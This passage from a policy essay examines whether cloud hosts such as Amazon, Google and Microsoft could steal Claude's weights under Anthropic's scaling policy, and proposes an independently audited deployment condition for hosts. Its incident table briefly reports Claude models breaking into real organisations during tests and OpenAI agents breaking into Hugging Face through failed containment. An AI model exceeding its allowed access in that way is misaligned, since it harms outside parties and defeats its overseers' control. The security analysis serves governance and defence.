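Karnofsky's clarification narrowed the exclusion, but it also weakened his defence, because it put data-centre managers who could walk up to a server but had no permission to open the weights back among the people Anthropic had promised to resist. Karnofsky accepted this. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, but he said that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' controls.

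So the argument, which had begun over a word, was now about whether the hosts' controls work, and neither man had evidence on that. They also never settled whether the hosts' top executives should count as having authorised access to Claude. Habryka thought it would be very odd to treat the head of a competing AI company that way.

### An exclusion that Anthropic did not use

Anthropic may have had a better defence in version 2.2's exclusion of roughly ten well-resourced non-state groups able to develop new attacks using flaws unknown to the software's maker. Habryka considered whether this exclusion covered the three hosts and decided it did not. He argued that they would not need such flaws to steal the weights from machines in their own data centres, and that any list long enough to include Amazon and Google would contain well over ten groups.

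His first point is doubtful, because the exclusion depends on a group's capabilities, regardless of the method it uses in a particular theft, and all three companies have the money and the researchers to find unknown flaws. Anthropic excluded such groups because it expected its model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm, which is plausible for Google or Microsoft. The objection about numbers is harder to answer. Neither Clinton nor Karnofsky relied on this exclusion in public.

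### How likely a host is to steal

Karnofsky also doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI was far more capable. Habryka agreed that a theft was unlikely. He saw about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He compared such a theft to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which was a huge scandal but did happen.

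Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, told Habryka on Twitter that the theft would be a felony and that getting caught would cost Microsoft far more than it could gain. Habryka answered with a hypothetical case in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, and stealing Claude's weights raises the chance of having it by ten percentage points. The theft would then be worth about 3% of the company's value. With a 10% chance of getting caught, it would be profitable on average if exposure cost Microsoft less than about 30% of its value. Habryka offered these numbers for a possible near future, and they leave out executives' risk of prison.

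The 6% is one person's guess, and the year it covered ended in November 2026. A year with no reported theft would be weak evidence against it, because Habryka already thought an attempt was unlikely and a successful theft might never be discovered.

Karnofsky's stronger argument was that the main threat at this level of capability came from individuals and small groups of terrorists, and that security good enough to stop most opportunistic attackers would contain it. A host that stole Claude would have every reason to keep the copy secret and use it to improve its own models, so the theft would do little to help a terrorist. It would matter more to the risk from automated AI research, because a competitor's gain is part of that danger. Karnofsky acknowledged that such theft could add appreciably to the risk once models became more capable.

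Weak security at a host could also let in outside attackers. In a postscript, Habryka said that Microsoft's data centres had a reputation for worse security than Google's or Amazon's, and guessed that many attackers without a state's resources could now access Claude's weights. He stressed that he was not confident of this and gave no evidence beyond the reputation. If he was right, Anthropic could not rely on the definition of "insider", because outside criminals were in scope on every reading. The only reply to this part of the post is Clinton's general assurance.

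### A smaller promise or a better check

Habryka objected that Anthropic was apparently not doing what its policy promised. He wanted people to see how little such a policy constrains a company, so that they would push for other kinds of governance. He did not think Anthropic's choice of hosts was especially reckless. He had long considered its security commitments unrealistically ambitious, and he was not sure that good security at Anthropic would benefit the world. A commenter suggested that it might not, because a developer that expects competitors to steal its models may spend less on racing ahead.

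He suggested three remedies, in order of preference: explicitly exempting major hosts, replacing the word "insider", or at least defining it clearly. None of these would have made the weights safer. An exemption would narrow the promise to fit existing practice, whereas a deployment condition would require evidence that the promise is being kept.

Anthropic made the final decision on whether it had kept its promise. Under version 2.2, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer decided what an unintentionally ambiguous passage meant, and Anthropic would then aim to clarify it in the next update. A critic could show that Anthropic's reading was strained, as Habryka largely did, but could not overrule it or find out what protections the hosts had.

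Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the passage, and that the exchange had added to his doubts about putting so much specific detail in the policy. Three months later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and replaced the detailed criteria with a call for a strong argument. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet.

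No outside party has published a report on how Amazon, Google or Microsoft protects Claude's weights. NCC Group's review covered the general design of one host's servers. Outsiders don't know how many people at each host have access to the machines, whether any of them could copy the weights, or how Anthropic has checked. An auditor with access to the buildings and staff lists could answer much of this, and could hire a team to try to steal the weights. But the auditor would first have to know which of the host's people the weights must be protected from, and version 2.2 did not make that clear.

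## The case for a deployment condition

The argument for a deployment condition has four premises:

1. A model's weights are at least as exposed as the copy held by the least secure company.
2. A developer cannot see how well a host protects the weights unless somebody checks.
3. Nobody can enforce a promise about security that nobody has verified.
4. A developer is more likely to stick to a condition it set before it had a finished model to sell.

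If all four premises are true, a developer should write the condition early and have an outside auditor check each host's security before the model weights arrive. Security researchers and critics of current frameworks have defended each premise, but nobody appears to have proposed the full condition.

RAND came closest to a deployment condition in 2024. Under its SL3 benchmark, any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach the weights "must be validated" to the developer's own level of security. Even SL2 requires an accredited outside organisation to review a system and try to break into it before it is considered secure. But RAND did not specify who should validate a supplier, and both rules are benchmarks, so a developer that falls short of them can still deploy.

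Two other proposals partly overlap with a deployment condition. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggested audits of data centres, with possible sanctions for developers and data centres that break the rules on large training runs. The audits would mainly look for hidden training runs, though auditors might also check chips for tampering. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, a list of options from a US government agency, includes licences for firms that receive model weights. Like a deployment condition, a licence would screen the recipient before the handover, but the government would set the rule instead of the developer.

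### The weakest holder

The first premise is based on RAND's warning about a second, less secure copy of the weights. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about AI companies as a whole in *Frontier AI Auditing*. A company may defend its public service well but its stored weights badly, and the risk is then "dominated by the weaker boundary". They also warned that auditors could approve a company's best-known deployment and miss a riskier copy elsewhere, such as custom weights in a customer's data centre.

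The weakest holder of a model's weights can account for much of the risk of theft. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer and two of its hosts each have a 1% chance per year of having the weights stolen from their systems, and a third host has a 4% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.96), or about 6.9%.

| What changes | Chance of a theft in a year |
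|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.9% |
| The developer halves its own risk | 6.4% |
| The worst host halves its risk | 4.9% |
| The worst host improves to 1% | 3.9% |
| The developer drops the worst host | 3.0% |

Dropping the worst host reduces the risk about eight times as much as halving the developer's own risk does. A developer that spends its whole security budget on its own buildings could therefore miss the larger reduction.

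The total is also higher than the worst host's 4%, because every extra copy adds some risk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping the weights in a few physical locations where another party can verify the security, including protection against insiders. RAND's SL3 benchmark similarly calls for a small number of centrally managed storage locations. It allows at most 20 people to make copies of the weights, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy.

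In practice the risks are unlikely to be independent, since hosts often buy the same chips and run the same software. Suppose all four holders use a chip with a flaw that accounts for the entire 1% risk at the three stronger holders and a quarter of the 4% risk at the weakest. Anyone who exploits the flaw can steal the weights from any of them. The total risk is then 4%. Improving the developer's other defences would not change the total, but dropping the weakest host would cut it to 1%. No choice of host can remove that last 1%, because only the chip's designer can fix the flaw. This correlation strengthens the case for checking the weakest host, and it is also a reason to check the chips.

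Thieves also choose their targets, so if the developer drops the worst host, a determined group may attack the next weakest, and the true risk would then be above 3.0%. The benefit of dropping a host also depends on how much risk differs between hosts. If all four holders had a 1% risk, no host would stand out. Nobody has published real figures of this kind, and known incidents give only a rough idea of them.

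### What a developer can see

A developer that rents servers can read its own logs and settings, but it relies on the host's description for much of the infrastructure underneath. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one such description from Amazon's framework. Amazon calls its cloud "architected to be the most secure" in the world and says that all its machines for training and running AI models have confidential computing properties. It also says its engineers must belong to approved groups and log in with hardware security tokens to work on its models.

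Even if all of this is true, a customer cannot tell from it whether an Amazon administrator could read the memory of a machine running the customer's model, or who decides which engineers join the approved groups. Large customers may get private briefings on these questions, which would weaken the second premise, but the briefings would still come from the host.

Brundage and colleagues propose addressing this problem by giving independent auditors deep access under strict controls, much as companies already do with financial auditors and hired hackers. They argue that companies cannot solve it by publishing more, because companies have good reasons to keep security details confidential and interpreting those details takes expertise.

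How much such an audit could establish depends on its depth. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company they are auditing. They can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels were not yet feasible in January 2026. An auditor could therefore catch a careless host, but might miss a way in that the host's executives had deliberately hidden. Verification is weakest against theft through such hidden access, which is the kind of theft at the centre of the dispute over Claude's weights.

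### Promises that nobody can check

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary promises to the White House, including one to protect unreleased model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that the companies had kept them. For the promise on model weights, they looked for cybersecurity measures, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on access to the weights. Companies scored an average of 17% on this promise, compared with 53% across all the promises. Eleven scored zero, including Meta and the chip designer Nvidia.

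These scores support the third premise because they show that an outsider could not tell whether most of the companies had kept their commitments. They are poor evidence that the companies' security was bad, since the companies had not promised to publish proof of their security, some do little model development, and the researchers counted only what each company had disclosed by the end of 2024. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments set a precise goal, apply to a particular part of the supply chain, and let the public verify the result.

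A private contract can have the same weakness, because a developer can sue a host for breaking its security promises only if it finds out. When a developer relies on a documented argument, it judges that argument itself, and thezvi notes that a company can always convince itself if the decision matters enough to it. Under a deployment condition, the developer would need a report from someone else, and anyone who learned that it had deployed without one could point to a clear violation of the condition.

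### Deciding before the model is ready

By the time a model is finished, the developer has paid for its training, customers are waiting for it, and a competitor may be about to release something similar. This is the worst time to ask whether a host is secure enough, because the developer has the most to lose from a delay.

According to thezvi, the main point of Anthropic's old fixed safety levels, for outsiders, was to make the company do what it had agreed to, even if that proved expensive, or admit that it had not. The current policy sets no condition that a model must meet before deployment, which thezvi considers its most important omission.

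*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique from October 2024, made the related complaint that an earlier revision had replaced some specific measures with a procedure that mostly consisted of two executives making a decision. The author wanted a policy that would be good enough if other developers adopted it, and suggested strong third-party auditing. The author later accepted that committing to particular measures in advance would waste resources, since nobody knows which will turn out to be best, and preferred broader commitments with outside audits. A deployment condition could follow that advice by specifying which attackers a host must stop and who judges whether it can, and letting the host choose its controls.

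Anthropic's record offers mixed evidence for the fourth premise. Anthropic had thought it might need ASL-3 protections for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and it decided before releasing Claude Opus 4 to launch that model under the ASL-3 standard. It said this let it develop and test the protections before it needed them, so a written standard did help it prepare. But Anthropic also narrowed the standard's coverage of insiders shortly before the release. A condition set in advance can protect against commercial pressure only if the developer cannot quickly rewrite it.

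### A model clause

A clause based on these arguments might read as follows:

1. This condition applies to every model that has crossed a capability threshold requiring protected weights, and to every model that the developer cannot show to be below one.
2. It covers every site that will hold a full or nearly full copy of the weights, including the developer's own sites. It also covers the chips and servers at those sites, and any contractor whose accounts can reach the weights.
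3. The developer may not send weights to a site until an independent assessor has reported that the site can stop the attackers named in the developer's security standard. Those attackers must include the site operator's employees. For models above the highest threshold, they must also include its top executives.
4. The assessor must inspect the actual service and buildings that will hold the weights, and must hire a team to try to steal a dummy file of the same size. A recent certificate may replace the inspection of any control it covers, but not the attempted theft.
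5. The report expires after 12 months. It expires immediately if the operator changes owner, suffers a serious breach, or moves the weights to a new building or type of chip.
6. The operator has seven days to fix a fault that opens a route to the weights, and 21 days to fix a lesser one. The assessor may allow one extension of 60 days if a temporary measure closes the route. The site may not receive new weights until the operator has fixed the fault.
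7. If the operator misses the deadline, or the report expires, the developer has 30 days to move its customers elsewhere and delete the weights. The assessor must confirm the deletion. If there are signs of a theft in progress, the developer must shut down the model at that site immediately.
8. Sites that are already running a covered model when this clause takes effect have six months to obtain their first report.
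9. The developer must publish each operator's name, the assessor's verdict and the expiry date. Any change that weakens this clause takes effect six months after the developer announces it.

The clause adapts its repair times from RAND's deadlines for software updates. At SL2, production systems must install security updates within 21 days, and at SL3 they must install critical ones within seven. Systems that miss the deadline lose access. But a flaw in a chip may have no quick repair, so the clause allows an extension if the operator can block the route another way.

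The expiry rule rests on the reasoning of Brundage and colleagues, who note that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding so that it lapses automatically when an assumption fails. The 12-month limit covers changes that nobody reports. To protect independence, they would require auditors to disclose financial ties, prevent companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and the industry. The clause would need similar rules for its assessors, especially if the developer pays them.

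Thiergart and colleagues suggest testing a sample of chips before accepting a delivery. The tests would check that the host cannot read a chip's protected memory, that the chip produces valid attestations, and that it rejects unsigned firmware. An assessor could reuse the results at every site with the same type of chip.

Thiergart and colleagues would also assess all suppliers continuously, and would check the suppliers' own suppliers and the companies one step further back. RAND's SL3 benchmark covers the full supply chain, including air conditioners. The clause covers less than either because a condition that required inspecting every parts maker might never allow a model to be deployed.

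The clause also lets the operator choose the controls. RAND's SL3 benchmark is more specific, calling for machines that no other organisation shares and, where a cloud provider stores the weights, a network reserved for sensitive data, such as Amazon's government cloud instead of its standard one. A host without these features could still pass, but the assessor would presumably ask what it had instead.

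The clause does not cover contractors who can only send questions to a model, or the theft of research know-how. RAND pointed out in its later study of algorithmic insights that a company can gather its weights in one place and guard them, but its insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people.

### Three hosts compared

Suppose a developer wants to put a covered model, below the highest threshold, at three sites. The first belongs to a large cloud company with FedRAMP High authorisation that refuses all customer inspections. The second belongs to a small AI cloud company that has only a basic SOC 2 report but invites customers to send hired attackers to test its security. The third is the developer's own data centre, which has no certificate.

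The table applies the four strengths of tie to each site. It splits the deployment condition into two versions, one that accepts a high-grade certificate as sufficient evidence and one that follows the model clause.

| Strength of tie | Large cloud | Small AI cloud | Developer's own data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Deploy | Deploy | Deploy |
| Documented argument | Deploy, citing the certificate | Deploy if the test results convince the developer | Deploy if the developer trusts its own controls |
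| Contractual requirement | Deploy once the host signs | Deploy once the host signs | Deploy, as there is no supplier to sign |
| Condition: certificate | Deploy | Wait | Wait |
| Condition: model clause | Wait until the host admits an assessor | Deploy if the site passes inspection and the attempted theft fails | Wait until an assessor has tested the site |

If a framework required only disclosure, a documented argument or a contract, all three sites could receive the weights within weeks. If it instead had a deployment condition that a high-grade certificate could satisfy, the large cloud could receive them and the small one could not. Under the model clause, the small cloud could receive them before the large one. The choice of evidence therefore matters about as much as the decision to have a condition.

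The difference between the ties is clearest when a test goes badly. The hired team might, for example, take over the controllers that start and manage the small cloud's servers and copy the dummy file on the fourth day. A developer bound only to disclose might then publish a general sentence about its security and carry on. A developer that owed a documented argument could argue that a real thief was unlikely to find the same route. A developer with a contract could demand a repair, but the weights might already be on the servers. Under the model clause, the small cloud would have to fix the fault before it received the weights. If the model was already running there, the small cloud would normally have seven days to repair the controllers before the developer had to start moving the model out.

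Deployment at the developer's own data centre also has to wait, because nobody outside the company has checked that site either. A contract would not help, because the developer would have to enforce it against itself. The developer may believe that its building is the safest of the three, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* judged in 2025 that no AI company met SL3. But the developer has the power to end this delay, because it can let an assessor in at any time.

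The large cloud is the hardest case for the model clause because it might be the safest site. Suppose its true risk of theft is 1% a year and the small cloud's is 4%, but the small cloud passes its test because the hired team runs out of time. A developer that followed the clause would then put its model on the riskier site. The developer could not have known either figure, and its confidence in the large cloud would have come from a good reputation and a certificate designed for government customers in general. Even so, the weights would be more likely to be stolen at the small cloud.

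The large cloud provider could change the verdict by admitting a single assessor whose report served all its AI customers. It would still have to show its defences to one outsider, but it could keep its ban on customer inspections.

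## The case against a deployment condition

No developer appears to have argued specifically against a deployment condition for hosts, but Anthropic has argued at length against binding commitments in general, and most of its reasons also apply to such a condition. Karnofsky (2026) gives the most detailed account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views on the rewrite he led.

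### If one developer waits

Anthropic's older policy promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. Anthropic now sees this as a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful company stops to improve its security and others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to separate what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. In remarks to TIME quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive questioned whether unilateral commitments make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

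Karnofsky doubts that a pause by one company would persuade anyone else to slow down, and thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see it as an opportunity. He also expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that its model is safe but cannot yet convince others that it is dangerous. Nine months after Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite paying for a randomised trial. He thinks a company that stopped work in that zone would look alarmist and help its competitors raise money.

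A deployment condition could be expensive in the same way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A developer that could not use a host until an assessor had reported might have to pay for idle machines. It might not find others quickly, because capacity under contract may still lack power and permits, a distinction made in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. Meanwhile, its customers could move to a competitor whose host nobody had checked.

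The benefit of acting alone also depends on who else has a dangerous model. Suppose, for illustration, that four developers have equally dangerous models and each has a 4% chance per year of losing its weights, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 15.1%. If one developer adopts a condition and cuts its own risk to 1%, that chance falls only to 12.4%. If all four do so, it falls to 3.9%. But if only one developer has a model that dangerous, its condition cuts the chance of a theft from 4% to 1%. The objection is therefore much weaker against a developer with a clear lead.

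The best reply is that a condition on hosts is much milder than a pause, because the developer can go on training and can serve its model from any site that has passed. Anthropic says it put its ASL-3 protections in place alone and "at reasonable costs", and its doubts concern much higher levels such as RAND's SL5. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will also accept embedded evaluators without waiting for competitors, although it wants its other proposals for pacing AI development to apply to everyone. It seems a single developer could manage alone to check a host's defences against criminals, but not against the strongest states, since Karnofsky sees no way to reach that level of security within about two years without a pause or something close to it.

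This reply fails if most large hosts refuse to let an assessor in. The developer would then have few places to run its model, and the condition would have nearly the same effect as the pause that Anthropic rejects.

Critics also point out that when one company loosens its commitments, it can affect what others do. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a "vicious cycle" in which weaker commitments speed up development and the extra speed becomes a reason to weaken them again. Williams and Freund, who accept that the collective action problem is real, worried in early 2026 that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse. By July, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta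 had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. That fits the prediction, though the companies may have been responding to the same pressures rather than to each other.

### What Anthropic promises if competitors act

Anthropic's answer to the problem is a set of commitments that depend on its competitors. The table applies them to hosts.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | How a host could matter |
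|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses the lead | A weak host could spoil the argument |
| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument | Delay until it matches their overall protection | Anthropic could offset a weak host with better safeguards elsewhere |
| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, not necessarily with a delay | If a competitor got assessors into its hosts, Anthropic would have to try to do the same |
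| A strong competitor has worse protection, and Anthropic has no clear lead | None | A weak host need not delay anything |

Anthropic's own list stops at the third row. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that it omits the fourth situation, which he called the most likely. Anthropic does have a procedure for a similar situation. If it decides that risk across the industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly because its own models add little, it must use its Risk Report to compare its protections with competitors' and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that reasoning plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. These requirements make the decision harder to take casually, but nobody outside the company has to agree to it.

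Karnofsky says these commitments mainly signal intentions, and that solving the coordination problem would take some other mechanism. He worries most that a company can seldom tell how well its competitors protect their models. Hosting must be one of the hardest parts of that protection to see, because the contracts are confidential and the buildings are closed. If one assessor reported on hosts that several developers used, each developer would have some of the evidence about its competitors' security required for these commitments. A deployment condition at one company could therefore help trigger Anthropic's promises to match its competitors, which now depend on what those competitors choose to reveal.

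### Hosts that build rival models

Anthropic would exempt developers from treating one another as threats to their weights if they were under a credible industry-wide safety regime. Nobody enforces such a regime today, so a developer that follows Anthropic's recommendations should presumably treat a rival that hosts its weights as a potential thief, unless it finds the threat implausible.

This affects most of Anthropic's computing power. Morningstar lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX among its suppliers, and SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes. The four differ a lot as developers. In July, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C and failed xAI. A regime that exempted both on the same terms would need a better reason than their membership.

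A regime for developers would bind Google but might not bind a cloud company that trains no frontier models. Under the exemption, developers could then stop guarding against theft by Google, a direct competitor, but would still have to guard against a cloud company with much less reason to steal. To avoid this, the regime would also have to cover hosting businesses.

Even then, somebody would have to check that Google's model builders could not reach the machines on which Google runs Claude. They would have to examine staff access, administrator accounts and logs inside the host, much as an assessor would under a deployment condition. The exemption might spare a developer from building expensive defences against its rivals, but the host would still need to be inspected.

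### Lists of controls that age badly

Anthropic considers fixed lists of security controls too rigid for future models. It would rather specify which attackers a developer must stop and let the developer argue that it can stop them. A list written for current servers may later omit the best defence and require one that no longer helps.

Karnofsky reports from inside Anthropic that the effort to reach ASL-3 security focused on a few measures, especially the caps on outgoing data. He thinks the caps were a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought that even sophisticated technical employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights. Others thought it required less, and Karnofsky thinks the company would probably have met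 that lower standard without the caps.

Karnofsky also describes how a strict rule can distort a company's judgement. Anthropic knew that its old policy would require a pause or a slowdown if it declared that a model had crossed one of its higher thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions. A deployment condition could create similar pressure. If crossing a threshold meant taking a model off the developer's largest host, the people judging the model would have a strong reason to place it just below the threshold.

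The model clause in the previous section partly meets these objections, because it specifies which attackers to defend against instead of which controls to use, and has an outsider judge the host's security. But the developer still decides whether a model falls under the clause, so assessing the host independently would not remove the pressure Karnofsky describes. Someone independent would also have to check the capability tests.

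Rigidity is a better argument against a fixed list of security requirements than against requiring approval before deployment. Karnofsky would like governments to adopt a system inspired by the FDA, the American drug regulator, in which developers have flexibility in how they make the case that risks are low. The FDA lets drug companies design much of their own evidence, but they cannot sell a new drug until the agency approves it. A deployment condition could work the same way, letting developers choose how to argue that a host is secure but requiring that the argument succeed before the host receives the weights.

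Somebody also has to decide whether the argument is good enough. Mowshowitz asks whether people who trust Anthropic to judge its own argument would trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to do the same. Anthropic's policy acknowledges that companies may disagree about what good risk management looks like, and says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. It suggests that standards organisations or auditors might do this by voluntary agreement until governments act. That is quite close to what supporters of a deployment condition want, except that Anthropic does not promise to wait for the third parties' decision.

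### Rules that a company drops

Some opponents expect a company to abandon a condition as soon as it becomes burdensome. Karnofsky does not believe that any frontier developer would slow down significantly because of a voluntary policy. He thinks it is better to admit this early than to keep a promise until it fails. Williams and Freund disliked the loss of the pause commitment at first, but similarly decided that honesty about constraints was better than a commitment a company would not follow in practice.

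Dropping a promise can itself do harm, because other people may have relied on it. One reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees describing the old policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety led in November 2026, accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Anthropic announced the February rewrite and explained it at length, so "quietly" hardly describes it, though the word is a fairer description of the May 2025 change to the insider footnote. The statement does not mention hosts or model weights.

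The financial cost to Anthropic seems to have been small so far. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company raised more than $81 billion in its share offering the day after the statement appeared, although investors had little time to react. If damage to reputation is the only penalty for dropping a condition, this suggests that opponents are right to doubt that one would last.

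But a written policy can change what a company does even if nobody can enforce it. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much more resistant to jailbreaks. That work included getting partners that serve Claude on their own platforms to run the same filters Anthropic uses. So a rule in Anthropic's framework has already changed practice on other companies' systems, at least for misuse. Karnofsky thinks such rules work best when the goal is ambitious but achievable. By that standard, a condition requiring hosts to stop criminals is more likely to work than one requiring them to stop every state.

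### Whether theft is the main danger

Opponents can also argue that a deployment condition takes too much effort for too small a risk. Anthropic reasoned this way when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 standard covers, treating jailbreaks as the larger danger. Karnofsky also considers theft by a partner unlikely, and he now doubts that protecting weights is the best use of a security team's time, though he still calls it extremely important. Engineers who prepare a data centre for an assessor could instead be fixing ordinary weaknesses or improving filters.

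The strength of this objection depends on what a thief would do with the copy. A rival host would probably keep a stolen model to itself, but a criminal who broke in through the host might publish it. Suppose a jailbreak works for two weeks before the developer closes it, while a published copy stays useful for two years, or 52 times as long. If equally many dangerous people used each, publication would cause as much expected harm as the jailbreak even if it were about fifty times less likely. In reality, fewer people could use the copy, because running it takes expensive hardware, but the developer could not ban them or fix the model.

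Proportionality is therefore a good reason for not requiring every host to be secure against its own executives today, but a much weaker reason for not checking hosts' defences against outsiders.

The objection also weakens as models improve, because even a secret copy of a model that automates AI research could speed up a competitor's research. For such models, Anthropic recommends a strong argument that stealing the weights will not make even users backed by leading states significantly more able to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic has told investors that it has reached this threshold. A developer could reasonably apply a light condition below that threshold and a demanding one above it, as the model clause does with host executives.

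### What opponents could support instead

Opponents who accept that hosts matter have at least three alternatives. Regulating hosts directly best addresses the collective action problem. A law could forbid any data centre to hold the weights of a covered model until a regulator had inspected the centre. European financial supervisors already oversee cloud companies that banks depend on. No developer would fall behind by waiting for an inspection, because its competitors' hosts would face the same one, and a host could not refuse without giving up all its business hosting covered models.

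The regulator would first need to know which buildings hold the weights, and only developers could tell it. Its inspectors would then have to test whether each site could stop the named attackers, including the site's own managers, and return when the hardware or the owner changed. Data-labelling vendors and other contractors would need separate rules, and so would data centres abroad. Mowshowitz warns that a government with an arbitrary veto over model releases could use it as leverage against a company. A regulator limited to the security of buildings would have less of this leverage, but it could still stop a release by closing a large enough site.

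Karnofsky observes that governments find it much easier to require something that developers already do, because policymakers worry about slowing the industry. If that is right, direct regulation will be more likely after at least one developer has shown that a large host can pass an independent inspection. This is a reason for at least one developer to adopt a condition voluntarily rather than wait for legislators, even if the longer-term aim is a law.

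Williams and Freund argued that Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation. The company has since shared a draft federal bill with a few congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its head of federal affairs describing the draft as a translation of the company's existing proposals. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz judges the bill not clearly better than no bill, because it would override so much state law. California can now penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework. If a federal law removed that power, a deployment condition written into a framework would become a voluntary promise again.

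A shared industry standard would be quicker than a law. Developers could agree on which attackers a host must stop and all accept one assessor's report. This would spread the cost and reduce the advantage of a company that skipped the check, although developers that stayed outside could still undercut the members. Someone would have to verify both the sites and that each member kept its weights off unapproved ones. The members would also have to keep the standard from simply matching what the largest hosts already do. Google, Amazon and Microsoft would be helping to write rules for their own data centres, so the assessors and the people who set the passing mark would need to be independent of all three.

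The remaining option would involve the least work for hosts. A developer would publish its argument that the weights are safe wherever they are held, and outside experts would review it. Karnofsky found that writing up the ASL-3 protections helped Anthropic see its weakest points, and that staff later hesitated to make changes they would have to explain in the next update. Anthropic's rules for reviewers are fairly strict. A reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in the company, individual reviewers cannot have close personal relationships there, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice.

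Such reviewers are scarce. Karnofsky says that many of Anthropic's employees share social circles with people at the nonprofits that might do the work, and could become major donors to those nonprofits. He also expects that government agencies would rather not comment publicly on a particular company. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create suitable organisations by committing to work with them.

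Anthropic asks reviewers to publish within 30 days of receiving a report, but it does not have to delay a model's deployment while they read it. The reviewers would also need evidence from the host. If an argument assumes that a cloud provider's administrators cannot read the memory of the machines running Claude, a reviewer can check whether the conclusion follows, but someone has to examine those machines and try to read their memory to find out whether the assumption is true.

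## How much risk comes through hosts and contractors

Opponents of a deployment condition doubt that theft through a third party is likely enough to justify inspecting every host. The known incidents at hosts, contractors and evaluators partly support this view. Most exposed customers' data or let people use a model without permission. An intruder reached model weights in only one of the cases below, and those weights were unfinished.

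The table sorts the main cases by the most sensitive thing anyone reached. "Audit" means the inspection and attempted theft that the model clause requires. The last column is a judgement based on published accounts.

| What someone reached | Case | Where the fault lay | Would an audit of the third party have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | First breach of Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Misused internal credentials | Possibly |
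| Model access | Anthropic's contractors used models without biological filters, 2025–26 | Anthropic's settings and vendors' weak vetting | The vetting, but not the settings |
| Model access | A few contractors obtained a key to Anthropic's models, 2026 | An undisclosed flaw | Possibly |
| Customer data | Second breach of Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Fireworks' own cloud provider | Only if it covered that provider |
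| Customer data | SemiAnalysis's tests of 25 AI clouds, 2026 | Hosts' old software and wrong settings | Yes |
| Customer data | Theft of US officials' email from Microsoft, 2023 | A stolen signing key | Probably |
| Outside systems | Claude models broke into real organisations during tests, 2026 | An evaluator's test environment | Probably |
| Outside systems | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, 2026 | Mainly OpenAI's containment | Mostly not |

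### Unfinished weights at an inference provider

Fireworks AI sells access to open AI models and has more than 10,000 customers. On October 6, 2026, it found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. It first said that the intruder had reached keys and tokens that some customers had stored with it, and that it had no evidence of access to their models. A month later, it expanded the list to include "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Fireworks said the evidence pointed to a criminal group.

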